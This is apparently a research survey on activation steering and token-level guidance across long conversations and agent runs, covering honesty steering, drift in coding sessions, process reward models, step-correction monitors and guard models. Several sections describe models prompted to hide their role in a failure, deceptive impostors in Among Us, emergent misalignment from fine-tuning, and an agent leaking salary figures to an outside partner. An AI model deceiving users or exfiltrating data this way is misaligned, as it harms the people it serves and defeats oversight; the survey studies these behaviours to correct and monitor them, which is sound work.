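*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with a fixed vector to two methods that adjust to each token. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the average activations of honest responses from those of dishonest ones at one layer. The classifier gives a unit vector v and a threshold m. The projection ρ measures how far a token's activation h lies along v, and a token with ρ below m counts as dishonest.

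Fixed steering changes every token by the same amount, where "gap" is the distance between the average projections of honest and dishonest responses:

new h = h + α × gap × v

The other two methods leave a token alone unless ρ is below m. Target steering moves the token to a chosen projection s, and mirror steering moves it across the threshold by an amount that depends on how far below it was:

- target: new h = h + (s − ρ) × v
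- mirror: new h = h + 2α × (m − ρ) × v

Suppose honest responses have an average projection of 6, dishonest ones have an average of 2, and the threshold is 4. With α = 1 and s = 6, three tokens would change as follows:

| Projection before steering | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 11 | 7 | 7 |

Fixed steering pushes the last token to 11, far beyond a typical honest response, although it needed no correction.

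### Conversations of five and ten turns

Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B malicious system prompts and tested whether steering could restore its normal behaviour. An unsteered copy of the model played the user. In 20 conversations of five turns, the prompt told the model to hide its part in a failure, and the user asked about one hidden aspect per turn. In 40 conversations of ten turns, the prompt told the model to be dismissive towards a distressed user.

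All three methods restored honesty and compassion, and neither trait faded by the end of the conversations. But under fixed steering, the compassionate replies became less coherent over the ten turns. The share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18% by turn nine. It rose less with target steering and stayed stable with mirror steering. In the shorter honesty conversations, it stayed below 5% for all three methods.

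Replies also repeated earlier replies. This repetition increases in any conversation because there is more earlier text to match, so steered models should be compared with the unsteered model. Fixed steering caused the most repetition across turns and mirror steering the least. In the honesty test, replies under mirror steering repeated earlier ones about as much as replies from the unsteered model with an honest prompt.

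The honesty result may be somewhat inflated, because the simulated user pressed harder whenever the model left something out. In a separate single-reply test, mirror steering scored only 62 out of 100 for honesty, compared with 93 for the model with an honest prompt.

A further test used Among Us, a game in which two impostors must deceive the other players over many turns. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. The effect evidently lasted long enough to change the outcome of games, but we can't tell from win rates whether it weakened during a game.

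### When the activations recover but the behaviour does not

Target and mirror steering both guarantee that no token remains below the threshold at the steered layer, but they only partly restored honesty in the single-reply tests on Qwen3.6-27B. The malicious prompt lowered honesty from 94 to 31. Target steering brought it back to 66 and mirror steering to 54, recovering 56% and 37% of the loss.

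The malicious prompt is part of the reason. On Llama, target steering restored honesty to 77 when applied to both the prompt and the reply, but only to 42 when applied to the reply alone. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt's activations weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts generating its reply. If only the reply is steered, the model can still attend to the original instruction at every token.

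The longer conversations showed the same gap between activations and text. Under fixed steering, the compassionate replies became more repetitive and less coherent while the average projection stayed high throughout, so a developer who monitored only the projection would have missed the decline.

A steering vector can also correct one behaviour while leaving related ones largely uncorrected. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions. Target steering raised the fine-tuned model's score on an honesty benchmark to 79%, above the original model's 56%. But its rate of misaligned answers fell only from 41% to 24%, while the original model's rate was zero.

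### Twenty turns

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested steering over the longest conversations. It steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts, such as islands or mathematical operations, in 30 conversations per method, each 20 turns long. Each reply was limited to 300 tokens, and the follow-up questions referred back to earlier replies. A language model judged whether each reply expressed the concept and whether it was at least somewhat fluent.

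A standard steering vector is the difference between average activations with and without the concept, so it also contains any difference in topic or style between the two sets of examples. A method called CCS compares the concept with many others and keeps only the directions along which the target concept varies more than the others do. In a test where most examples were deliberately given the same topic, a vector without this filter pointed largely towards the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.07 for CCS.

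The table compares the first three turns with the last three.

| Method | Expresses the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Linear-AcT, which edits several layers | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Standard vector | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| RepE, another way to find a vector | 30% → 34% | 39% → 6% | 15% → 2% |
| System prompt, no steering | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
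| Neither | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

The last column shows a decline for both the standard vector and the system prompt, but for different reasons. With the standard vector, replies collapsed into repetition, though they expressed the concept as often at the end as at the beginning. Replies with the system prompt stayed fluent but mentioned the concept less often over time. CCS replies also lost some fluency, but they expressed the concept as often as before.

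CCS's final lead over the system prompt, 80% to 71%, could be due to chance. Each figure covers about 90 replies from 30 conversations, and replies from the same conversation are not independent. After the first turn, the judge also stopped checking whether replies addressed the user's question, so a fluent reply about islands could count as a success even if it ignored the question. The much larger gap between CCS and the standard vector is harder to dismiss, but Xenos and colleagues chose each method's settings on the first turn, and a weaker setting might have lasted longer.

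### How steering can build up

The usual explanation for the repetition is that steering affects later tokens as well as the current one, through both the text and the cache. A compassionate reply stays in the context and makes further compassionate phrases more likely. The model also caches intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute the whole conversation for every new one. If steering has changed a token's activation, the cached results from the layers above the edit are altered too, and the model uses them to compute later tokens.

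A simplified calculation shows how this could get out of hand. Suppose steering adds 1 unit of a trait in every turn, and the context passes on a share r of the previous turn's level:

level now = 1 + r × previous level

The level rises from 1 towards 2 when r = 0.5, and towards 10 when r = 0.9, reaching 8.8 by turn 20. Text can express a concept only so strongly, so the excess might appear as repetition. This would fit the standard vector's results, in which the concept stayed steady while fluency collapsed.

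Projection-based steering should limit the build-up, because it adds less when the text has already moved the activations in the right direction. But it measures activations only at the layer it edits, and cached edits affect only the layers above, so it can't detect or correct the build-up there.

Xenos and colleagues attribute the breakdown of the standard methods to the cache, which they kept throughout each conversation. But they did not run the same conversations with an unsteered cache, so they can't separate the effect of the cache from that of the text.

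### A long answer in which the effect lasted

The two routes were separated in a study of long reasoning. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, steered Qwen3-1.7B to spend less time doubting and rechecking its work. The vector comes from translating activations into written explanations, replacing a prediction of doubt with a prediction that the solution continues, and translating the result back. VERS adds this vector only at paragraph breaks:

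new h = h + α × (length of h) × v

At α = 1, the added vector is as long as the activation itself, which is a strong edit.

Steering did not fade in an early test that applied it at every paragraph break. It removed 99% to 100% of the paragraphs that opened with doubt, from the first paragraph to the 50th. Vitenko then ran 789 steered answers through the model again, with and without the edits. The edits in the cache changed 99.1% of later token probabilities by less than 20%, so the cache contributed very little.

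VERS edits about one token per paragraph, while the methods in the 20-turn test edit every token and leave far more altered results in the cache. The VERS finding shows that cached edits don't always accumulate, but they may still have caused the standard vector's collapse. Steering strength also matters. At α = 2, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached the token limit in 39% of its attempts at competition problems, which Vitenko attributes to loops.

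Removing doubt may also be easier to sustain than adding a concept, since many paragraphs of ordinary mathematical text express no doubt. The measure covers only 13 English words and phrases, such as "Wait", so it misses checks phrased in other ways. It would also miss checks written in Chinese, and the steered 1.7-billion-parameter model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at competition problems.

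On 500 MATH problems, stable steering shortened the average answer from 5,602 to 3,848 tokens but lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points overall and by 8 points on the hardest problems. A judge who did not know which answers were steered found the correct ones almost equally acceptable as worked examples, 83.5% compared with 85%. The trait lasted and the text stayed readable, but the model probably skipped some necessary checks.

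### Fading in an unfamiliar context

*DIAL* (2026) offers the clearest example of a trait that weakens under continuous steering. Its training target is a form of token-level guidance. The same frozen model computes next-token probabilities with and without an instruction, and the rule combines them:

target(next token) ∝ base(next token) × (prompted(next token) / base(next token))^α

At α = 1, the rule reproduces the prompted model, and a larger α exaggerates the effect of the instruction. Because the rule requires two passes through the model for every token, DIAL trains a small network, the adapter, to produce similar probabilities by editing activations in a single pass. Like projection-based steering, the adapter edits a token only when its activation is below a threshold, but it chooses a new direction and threshold for each token.

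In the multi-turn test, each conversation had ten separate requests, and all replies stayed in the context. Two language models scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed a concept. The overall score also included fluency and whether the reply addressed the request.

| Method | Concept, turn 1 | Concept, turn 2 | Concept, turn 10 | Overall, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the first message only | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
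| DIAL at α = 2 | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Instruction in every message | | | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| Instruction in every message, plus DIAL | | | 1.62 | 1.47 |

An instruction given once had almost no effect by turn ten, when an unsteered model scored 0.16. DIAL kept more of the concept but still lost over half of it. From turn two onwards, DIAL scored 0.65 lower than when it received the same requests on their own, so the requests themselves don't explain the decline.

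The adapter had been trained only on single replies, so conversations were unlike its training data. The researchers trained another version with one to four earlier turns placed before half of the training requests, and its overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the ten turns. Those earlier turns were unrelated to the request, so the adapter did not need training on its own steered conversations. This suggests that the fading came mainly from distribution shift rather than a feedback loop.

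Another experiment supports this. In use, the adapter reads the 16 most recent activations after steering has edited them. Training it on edited activations as well, to match this, did not improve single replies overall and made them worse at α = 1. The long-context training took 12 GPU-hours, compared with 4 for the original training. Repeating the instruction in every message worked about as well and required no training.

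The prompt alone lasted much better in the 20-turn test by Xenos and colleagues. The models and wording differed, but the type of conversation probably mattered too. The follow-up questions in that test referred back to replies that already contained the concept, whereas the subject kept changing in DIAL's requests. In the simplified calculation, r was probably higher for the 20-turn test and close to zero for DIAL's.

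### Drift in coding sessions

All these conversations are short compared with real work by coding agents. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long agent sessions, mostly programming, with 28 to 2,484 user turns each. They measured whether models still answered like a standard assistant, for example by declining to name a favourite programming language. To avoid disturbing a session, they copied its context at a chosen point, asked an unrelated question and discarded the copy. As a control, they replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length.

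Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale after a real session than after the filler. In a session with 9,643 agent steps, the gap averaged 0.72 points across 12 measurements. It was present at the first measurement and did not grow steadily. Compaction, in which the system condenses earlier context to save space, did not reliably remove the gap. Shuffled and unrelated sessions had a comparable effect, so the cause seems to be coding content in general rather than the history of a particular session.

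Ding and colleagues found that inserting one short exchange, with a reminder of the assistant's role and an example of the expected style, restored the usual tone in nearly all the models they tested. The effect did not noticeably decay over the stretches they examined. However, results from placebo exchanges suggest that part of the effect would come from any interruption that resets the tone.

For steering, the fact that the drift starts early matters more than its size. The number of turns poorly predicts how far a model has drifted, and ten turns of chat may be an easier test than a few turns full of code and tool output. A steering test on long sessions would need the same kind of control, an equally long context with different content, to separate the effect of length from that of content.

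### Should steering weaken over time?

If steering builds up, one remedy is to reduce its strength as the conversation continues. Xenos and colleagues suggest this for conversations of more than 20 turns but did not test it. In the simplified calculation, keeping the trait at a level of 1 requires a push of 1 in the first turn and 1 − r in every later turn. If the push drops to zero instead, the trait fades with the context, and at r = 0.5 only 0.1% of it is left after ten more turns.

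The right schedule for steering strength therefore depends on how much of the effect carries over through the context, which varies with the conversation. DIAL's trait faded under constant strength, so weakening the steering would presumably have made the fading worse. With VERS, the effect didn't build up, so it didn't need reducing. Gradually weakening the steering also brought no consistent advantage in Zhu and Zhu's tests on single answers.

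Projection-based steering needs no schedule because it responds to the text. In the conversations run by Herbster and colleagues, target and mirror steering moved the activations far less than fixed steering did, and the projections approached those of the normally behaving model over time. But the method depends on a well-placed threshold. On Llama, many neutral tokens fell below the honesty threshold, so target steering needlessly corrected harmless text and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 16 points. Mirror steering makes only small changes to tokens just below the threshold, and it lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

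### What carries over to token-level guidance

The effects of token-level guidance can build up only through the text, because guidance doesn't change the results stored in the cache. Vitenko's test of cached edits therefore doesn't apply to guidance, and neither would a steering breakdown caused by the cache.

Repetition caused by the text could carry over to token-level guidance, depending on the scorer. Suppose a scorer always triples the odds of consoling phrases. If the base model gives such a phrase a probability of 10%, guidance raises it to 25%. Once earlier consoling replies have raised the base probability to 50%, guidance raises it to 75%. Like a fixed steering vector, such a scorer keeps pushing toward the trait even when the reply already has plenty of it.

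A true value function would behave more like projection-based steering, because it stops affecting the choice once every candidate is equally likely to lead to a compassionate reply. Many guidance methods consider only the base model's most likely tokens. This helps prevent gibberish but not necessarily loops, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is often a likely continuation.

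Incidental features are probably a problem for reward models too. A reward model that scores a certain style highly along with compassion would favour that style at every token, and each guided reply would add more of it to the context. CCS's filter works on activations, so a reward model would need a different fix, such as training on pairs that match in style.

*DIAL* is the most relevant to guidance, because its adapter imitates a guidance rule and the cause of its fading could also affect scorers. A scorer trained on single replies could become unreliable from the second turn on, and training it with earlier turns in the context is an obvious remedy to try. The rule behind DIAL also has a weakness if the instruction appears only in the first message. By turn ten, the prompted model expressed the concept about as weakly as the unprompted one. Their probabilities would then be nearly the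 same, so raising the ratio between them to a higher power would have little effect.

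## What does guidance achieve over an agent's whole run?

The steered conversations of up to 20 turns produced only text, so a better reply could always follow a bad one. An agent also edits files, buys products and sends messages, and the effects of those actions remain at the next step. Researchers have tested several ways of guiding agents through complete runs, but nearly all of these methods choose among whole actions or insert advice into the agent's context. Very few studies change token probabilities throughout a run.

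### When tokens become actions

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) formally describes a run in which the agent's outputs and its observations are both strings of tokens, but the agent chooses only the outputs. In a simulated car sale from *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023), for example, the agent writes the seller's lines and the environment writes the buyer's, so guidance applies only to the seller's lines.

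When outside results are uncertain, the exact next-token rule overvalues lucky results. Suppose one action earns a reward of 0.6 for certain, and another earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, depending on what a website returns. The certain action has the higher average reward. But the rule averages exp(reward/β), which at β = 0.1 gives the risky action 27 times the value of the certain one. The correct rule averages the reward over outside results before taking the exponential, which gives the certain action 2.7 times the value of the risky one.

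Many actions also can't be undone. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) points out that a single misstep, such as entering login details, can cause irreversible harm, and that methods that supervise only the final response miss the actions that cause it. In principle, token-level guidance has an advantage here because it can act before the agent finishes writing a tool call. The dangerous part may be only a few tokens long, such as the recipient of an email.

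But the scorer often needs the whole history to detect harm. Suppose an agent opens a salary file to answer an internal question, copies some figures into a project report and later sends the report to an outside partner. Each step looks routine, and the last one is harmful only because of the first two. A scorer that reads only the latest action lacks the information to detect the harm.

### What 99% reliability per step adds up to

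If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the run, its chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99^100 = 37%

This calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake and that mistakes are independent, but neither is generally true. An agent that clicks the wrong link can often press the back button. If it repairs a share r of its mistakes before they matter, the chance of success becomes (1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))^100. The table shows how much the result depends on such assumptions when the average error rate is held at 1% per step.

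| Assumption | Runs of 100 steps that succeed |
|---|---|
| Independent mistakes, no repairs | 37% |
| The agent repairs half of its mistakes | 61% |
| The agent repairs 90% of its mistakes | 90% |
| The same, but mistakes at five irreversible steps are final | 86% |
| No repairs, but all mistakes fall in the hardest 10% of tasks | 90% |

In the fourth row, the five irreversible steps cause about a third of all failures, so they deserve far more checking than the other 95.

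The last row has as many mistakes as the first, but they are concentrated in a few tasks, where the agent errs at 10% of its steps, so most runs contain no mistakes. A second attempt would raise the success rate from 37% to 60% if mistakes were independent, but the rate here would stay at 90% because the agent would fail the same hard tasks again.

Real mistakes are probably correlated. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists typical failures of long runs, such as losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job done or drifting from the goal. Each of these can make many later steps wrong. Context also affects behaviour. In the CONTEXTECHO experiments, coding content shifted models' behaviour from the first measurement onwards. Predicting how an agent will do over a long run therefore requires knowing how its mistakes cluster and how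 many it repairs, as well as its per-step success rate.

### Token-level guidance through complete runs

The earliest relevant method comes from dialogue. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) introduced ILQL, which learns token values from a fixed set of recorded conversations. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) gives its rule as

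guided(token) ∝ base(token) × exp(η × (Q − V))

where Q is the value of the text with the new token, V is the value of the text without it, and η sets the strength. V cancels in the rescaling. In a dialogue task about images, guiding every token worked at least as well as the methods that chose among complete utterances, and it was generally much faster.

Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) come closest to a direct test on agents in *Q-SFT*. They train two copies of the same language model on recorded runs. One copy learns to imitate the runs and serves as the base model. The other learns token probabilities that represent values, and guidance multiplies each base probability by the exponential of the corresponding value. The table compares the guided model with the base model alone, ILQL, and a larger model that received only a prompt.

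| Task | Imitation, no guidance | ILQL | Q-SFT | Larger prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle, up to 6 guesses | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 | −4.96 |
| Twenty Questions | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 | −13.2 |
| WebShop, simulated shopping, score from 0 to 1 | 0.55 | | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| ALFWorld, simulated housework, average success over six task types | 13.7% | 9.5% | 22.0% | 20.7% |

In the first two tasks, each wrong guess or question lowers the score by one point. Guidance with Q-SFT therefore saved about four questions per game of Twenty Questions. In ALFWorld, where the recorded runs had up to 30 steps, it raised the average success rate by about 8 percentage points.

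ILQL also helped in the two games but did worse than no guidance on four of the six types of household tasks. So token-level guidance can make an agent worse over a whole run, even when it works well in a game with a few turns.

The absolute results are also modest. GPT-3.5 had succeeded in 34% of the recorded ALFWorld runs, more than any method's average in the table, although the mix of task types may differ. The language model used for WebShop and Twenty Questions had only 345 million parameters.

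Q-SFT's value estimates are conservative by design. Hong and colleagues prove that, for actions with a non-negligible value, each estimate lies between the true value and the true value multiplied by the action's probability in the recorded data. If a token has a true value of 0.8 but appeared only 1% of the time, its estimate could be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.8. This helps avoid overrating unfamiliar actions, but guidance may undervalue a rare action that would have saved the run.

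There is even less work on safety. *TrustAgent* (2024) mentions controlling decoding to keep unsafe steps out of an agent's plan, but its experiments use only prompting for this stage. The method in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) filters out tokens whose estimated safety value is too low and bounds the probability of intervening when the base model's response would have been safe anyway. The paper describes this method for single responses.

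A bound of this kind would have to be very tight for agents. If guidance interferes with 1% of safe outputs, and the errors are independent, it will interfere at least once in about 40% of harmless 50-step runs.

*KARL* (2026) shows why researchers might choose between whole steps even when they have a value for each token. It applies Value-Guided Search to agents that answer questions by searching large document collections. A 4-billion-parameter value model learns to predict success from every token the agent writes, while training ignores tokens from tools. The search uses these predictions only to choose between two complete candidate steps. The agent can take up to 50 steps in some training runs, and it condenses its own history when it gets too long. The benefit of this search varied by task, whereas generating several complete runs and letting the agent combine their answers helped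 across the benchmark.

Direct evidence on token-level guidance for agents therefore comes only from a few games and simulated environments, mostly with small, old models. None of these tests covers hundreds of steps or measures whether guidance prevents harmful actions.

### Choosing actions by promise and progress

More has been written about agent PRMs, which score whole steps. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue that a PRM for agents should not simply label steps as correct or incorrect, because a wrong click may do no lasting harm and a useful step may seem to lead away from the goal. For example, an agent trying to post a comment on a website may first have to leave the page to log in.

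AgentPRM therefore learns promise, which is the expected final success after an action, and progress, which is the change in promise from one action to the next. Logging in makes success more likely, so a true value function would already give the login page a high value. This example mainly supports using expected success instead of apparent closeness to the goal.

The benefit of learning progress is easier to see from the errors. If e is the difference between the estimated promise and its training target, the two parts of the loss are

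promise loss = e(now)², progress loss = (e(now) − e(one step earlier))²

The progress loss is zero when two consecutive estimates are both 0.1 too high, but 0.04 when one is 0.1 too high and the next is 0.1 too low. Training therefore pushes consecutive estimates toward equal errors, which do less harm when a search compares candidates.

In tests, a beam search kept several partial runs and sampled several next actions for each. The narrow search kept two runs and sampled two actions for each, while the wide search kept eight runs and sampled eight actions for each. Runs could last up to six rounds in WebShop and up to 20 in both BabyAI (a grid world) and TextCraft (a crafting game). The arrows in the table show the change from narrow to wide search.

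| Agent and task | Fine-tuned agent, no search | Outcome reward model | Promise only | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, WebShop | 46.0 | 51.0 → 57.0 | 50.5 → 54.5 | 61.0 → 76.0 |
| 3 billion, BabyAI | 67.4 | 83.9 → 83.7 | 72.7 → 89.1 | 84.4 → 89.8 |
| 3 billion, TextCraft | 29.8 | 38.1 → 43.3 | 39.1 → 44.3 | 47.4 → 56.7 |
| 0.5 billion, WebShop | 30.5 | 19.5 → 8.0 | 30.0 → 57.5 | 30.5 → 62.5 |

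AgentPRM's results improved with a wider search in every case shown. With the smallest agent, search guided by the outcome reward model did worse than no search, and widening the search cut success to 8%. This looks like the over-optimisation seen in mathematics.

The method would be harder to use outside these environments, which can be copied and are deterministic. The search continues up to eight versions of the same run, and each version needs its own copy of the environment. On a live shopping site, the search could place up to eight real orders. The definition of progress also assumes that an action always has the same result. If a website happens to be down, the chance of success falls, and the method wrongly attributes that fall to the agent's next action.

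### Scoring a step when the history keeps growing

Tool responses can add thousands of tokens per step, and in Plan-RewardBench, evaluators became much less accurate beyond 32,000 tokens. *PRInTS* (Lee, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) keeps the scorer's input short by having the scorer maintain a summary. After each step, the scorer, a 4-billion-parameter model, updates its previous summary using the latest tool response and the agent's new step. To choose the next step, it scores four candidates and the agent executes only the highest-scoring one, so the method doesn't need copies of the environment.

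The scores estimate information gain, which is how much a step raises the chance of reaching the right answer. For training, the researchers run the agent to the end eight times from just before a step and eight times from just after it. If four of the eight runs succeed before the step and seven succeed after it, the chance has risen by 37.5 percentage points. The scale runs from −4 to 4, where 4 is a rise of 100 points, so this step scores 1.5.

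PRInTS raised average accuracy on questions that require web research for three different agents, without retraining them:

| Agent | No guidance | PRInTS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.5% | 38.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30 billion parameters | 62.9% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one benchmark only | 40.0% | 44.0% |

The summary accounts for much of the benefit. On a subset of the questions, Qwen3-32B reached 47.2% when the scorer read summaries, 44.1% when it read only the last two steps, and 39.5% when it read the full history. The full history may have done worst partly because the scorer was trained on summaries and was less suited to other input.

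A summary can also lose something that matters later. If the user says in the first message not to contact a client and the summary drops this instruction, the scorer can't penalise an email to that client 30 steps later.

On one set of questions, PRInTS raised accuracy by 2.5, 3.8 and 8.9 percentage points with two, four and eight candidate steps, but accuracy fell back with 16. Lee and colleagues attribute the decline to steps that look informative. With many candidates, at least one usually looks likely to resolve some remaining doubt, and it scores higher than a step that gives the final answer. The agent then keeps searching until it runs out of steps. In one run, the agent had correctly guessed "mice", but the scorer marked the answer down for lack of evidence.

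### How well scorers judge single tool calls

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether scorers can distinguish good tool calls from bad ones. Each of its 984 cases contains the history of a run, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. In one case, the user wants to copy some files. The wrong action issues the copy command directly, which matches the request but fails because the tool works only within the current folder. The correct action changes folder first. A scorer that checks only whether an action fits the user's intention would not detect the error.

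| Scorer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Four PRMs for mathematics or web browsing | 49–53% |
| Open language models, 1.7 to 70 billion parameters | 43–63% |
| GPT-5 | 74.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.1% |
| Best specialised PRM, 4 billion parameters | 78.6% |

PRMs trained for other kinds of tasks were therefore almost useless here. The specialised PRM's lead comes entirely from one of the benchmark's four parts, so it is less secure than it seems. On that part, it scored 86% after training on similar cases, while GPT-5 and Claude scored below 50%. Those low scores are hard to explain, because both models had helped verify the benchmark's labels. On the other three parts, GPT-5 and Claude averaged about 85% and the specialised PRM 76%.

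A scorer's accuracy on the benchmark predicts how useful it will be. When different scorers chose the best of eight candidates in two tool-use environments, the more accurate ones produced larger gains. Scorers with less than 50% accuracy often made the agent perform worse than it did without guidance.

PRMs can also struggle to generalise to new tools. Two specialised PRMs trained on labelled examples had relative accuracy drops of 20% and 14% in unfamiliar environments. A third, trained by reinforcement learning, improved by 22% in those environments.

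### Correcting every step of 1,864 runs

A PRM ranks the available actions, but it doesn't show whether intervening at a given step would change the outcome. In October 2026, Li, Duan and colleagues measured this directly in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They recorded 1,864 runs by two agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, in ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. They then returned to every step except the last, about 11 per run, and tried four kinds of correction, letting the agent finish after each one. This produced about 82,000 continuations.

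- **Reflection:** the agent's own model compares the current state with the goal.
- **Critic feedback:** a critic checks the work in a copy of the environment and suggests a corrected action.
- **Stronger model:** a more capable model writes the next action, and the agent executes it as given.
- **Memory-based guidance:** an adviser reads the run and a note about common failures, then sends a diagnosis and suggests what to do next.

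All four insert a message into the agent's context, and one dictates the next action. None directly changes the agent's token probabilities, so the results apply to token-level guidance only by analogy.

Corrections often did harm. In AppWorld, a correction at a random step of a successful run lowered the score with every method. In the worst cases, it turned 14% of Gemma's successes and 32% of Qwen's into failures. Some of this harm may come from restarting the run, which can change the outcome even without a correction.

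### Detecting failure and finding the right step

One remedy is to correct the agent only when it seems uncertain. The researchers computed 14 measures of uncertainty at every step, most of them from the agent's token probabilities. Together, these measures detected failure moderately well, ranking a failed AppWorld run above a successful one up to 73% of the time for Gemma and 71% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing.

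The measures were much worse at showing where a correction would help than at detecting failing runs, and those that were best at one tended not to be best at the other. Asking the model whether its own step was correct was among the weakest ways to detect Gemma's failures, but the answers were the measure most consistently related to where corrections helped. Even so, their typical correlation with the benefit of memory-based guidance across a run's steps was only 0.15. The best steps to correct also differed almost completely among the four kinds of correction.

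The steps where an agent is most likely to fail aren't always the ones where correction helps most. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of success at one step, with or without help, and a 60% chance at another, which help would raise to 80%. A failure detector would flag the first step, but only the second is worth correcting.

In recoverable AppWorld runs, correcting a step helped most in the middle of the run, whereas the first error that a judge identified tended to be in the last third, so the best step to correct was usually not the first mistake. Correcting a step that the judge considered wrong even helped less than correcting one that it considered right.

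Hu and colleagues used an entropy gate to choose which tokens to guide. The gate worked well in short answers, but these results give reason to doubt that uncertainty alone would be enough to identify the decisive steps of an agent run.

### A learned value of steering

Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor, VoS, on the measured outcomes. Its target is

value of steering = final score with the correction − final score without it

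VoS predicts this value at each step from all 14 uncertainty measures and the step number, and uses memory-based guidance when the prediction is high enough. The researchers set the threshold using a harm budget. A budget of 10%, for example, means that only 10% of the successful training runs ever exceed the threshold. This limits unnecessary corrections per run rather than per step, so longer runs don't automatically use up more of the budget. Because the limit is calibrated on training runs, it isn't guaranteed to hold for new ones.

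VoS can act during a run or after it. When it acts afterward, it reads the finished run without access to the score and may restart the run from one of its steps.

| Environment and agent | No correction | VoS during the run | VoS with rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
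| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 65.6 | 67.1 |

VoS improved all 12 results, by 7.8 points on average. It beat the strongest of five earlier methods in 11 of the 12, and its average lead across all 12 was 2.9 points. Correcting every run once was much riskier and lowered Qwen's score in AppWorld by 9.9 points.

Nearly half of the total gain comes from Qwen in ALFWorld. Without those two results, the average gain is 4.9 points. In some cases, restarting alone also helps. Gemma in ALFWorld gained 10.7 points with rollback, of which restarting from the same step without any message accounts for 5.7 and the advice for only 5.0. For Qwen in AppWorld, the advice added no measurable gain when VoS acted during the run.

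The monitor's training target affected the results. For Gemma in AppWorld with rollback, a monitor trained to predict failure scored 69.3, barely above the 69.0 without correction. Monitors trained like PRMs scored 71.6 when the target was the correctness of steps and 71.4 when it was the chance of success without help. VoS scored 73.4. When the monitors acted during the run, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

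A token-level scorer compares candidates, so it already estimates how much the choice between them matters. But a gate that turned guidance on whenever success looked unlikely would repeat the failure detector's mistake. Measuring the effect of guidance at each point would avoid this, but would take a lot of compute. VoS had to generate new continuations for every environment, agent and kind of correction, and it also needs access to the agent's token probabilities.

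### Going back when actions have consequences

Rollback worked in these experiments because the researchers could replay a run in a simulated environment up to any step. Outside a simulation, deleting an action such as sending an email from the agent's record doesn't undo it.

Acting during the run, without rollback, reduced the gain surprisingly little. VoS gained an average of 6.9 points this way, compared with 8.7 with rollback, and most of that difference came from Qwen in ALFWorld. A single correction was also usually enough to get most of the gain. With up to five corrections allowed per run for Gemma in AppWorld, the first achieved at least 70% of the best gain for every method that helped.

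Irreversible actions have to be checked before the agent executes them. In *ToolSafe* (2026), a guard model reads the user's request, all earlier actions and observations, and the proposed tool call, then decides whether the call is safe. The guard could stop the agent from sending the salary figures to the outside partner, but only if it connects the report with the file the agent opened many steps earlier.
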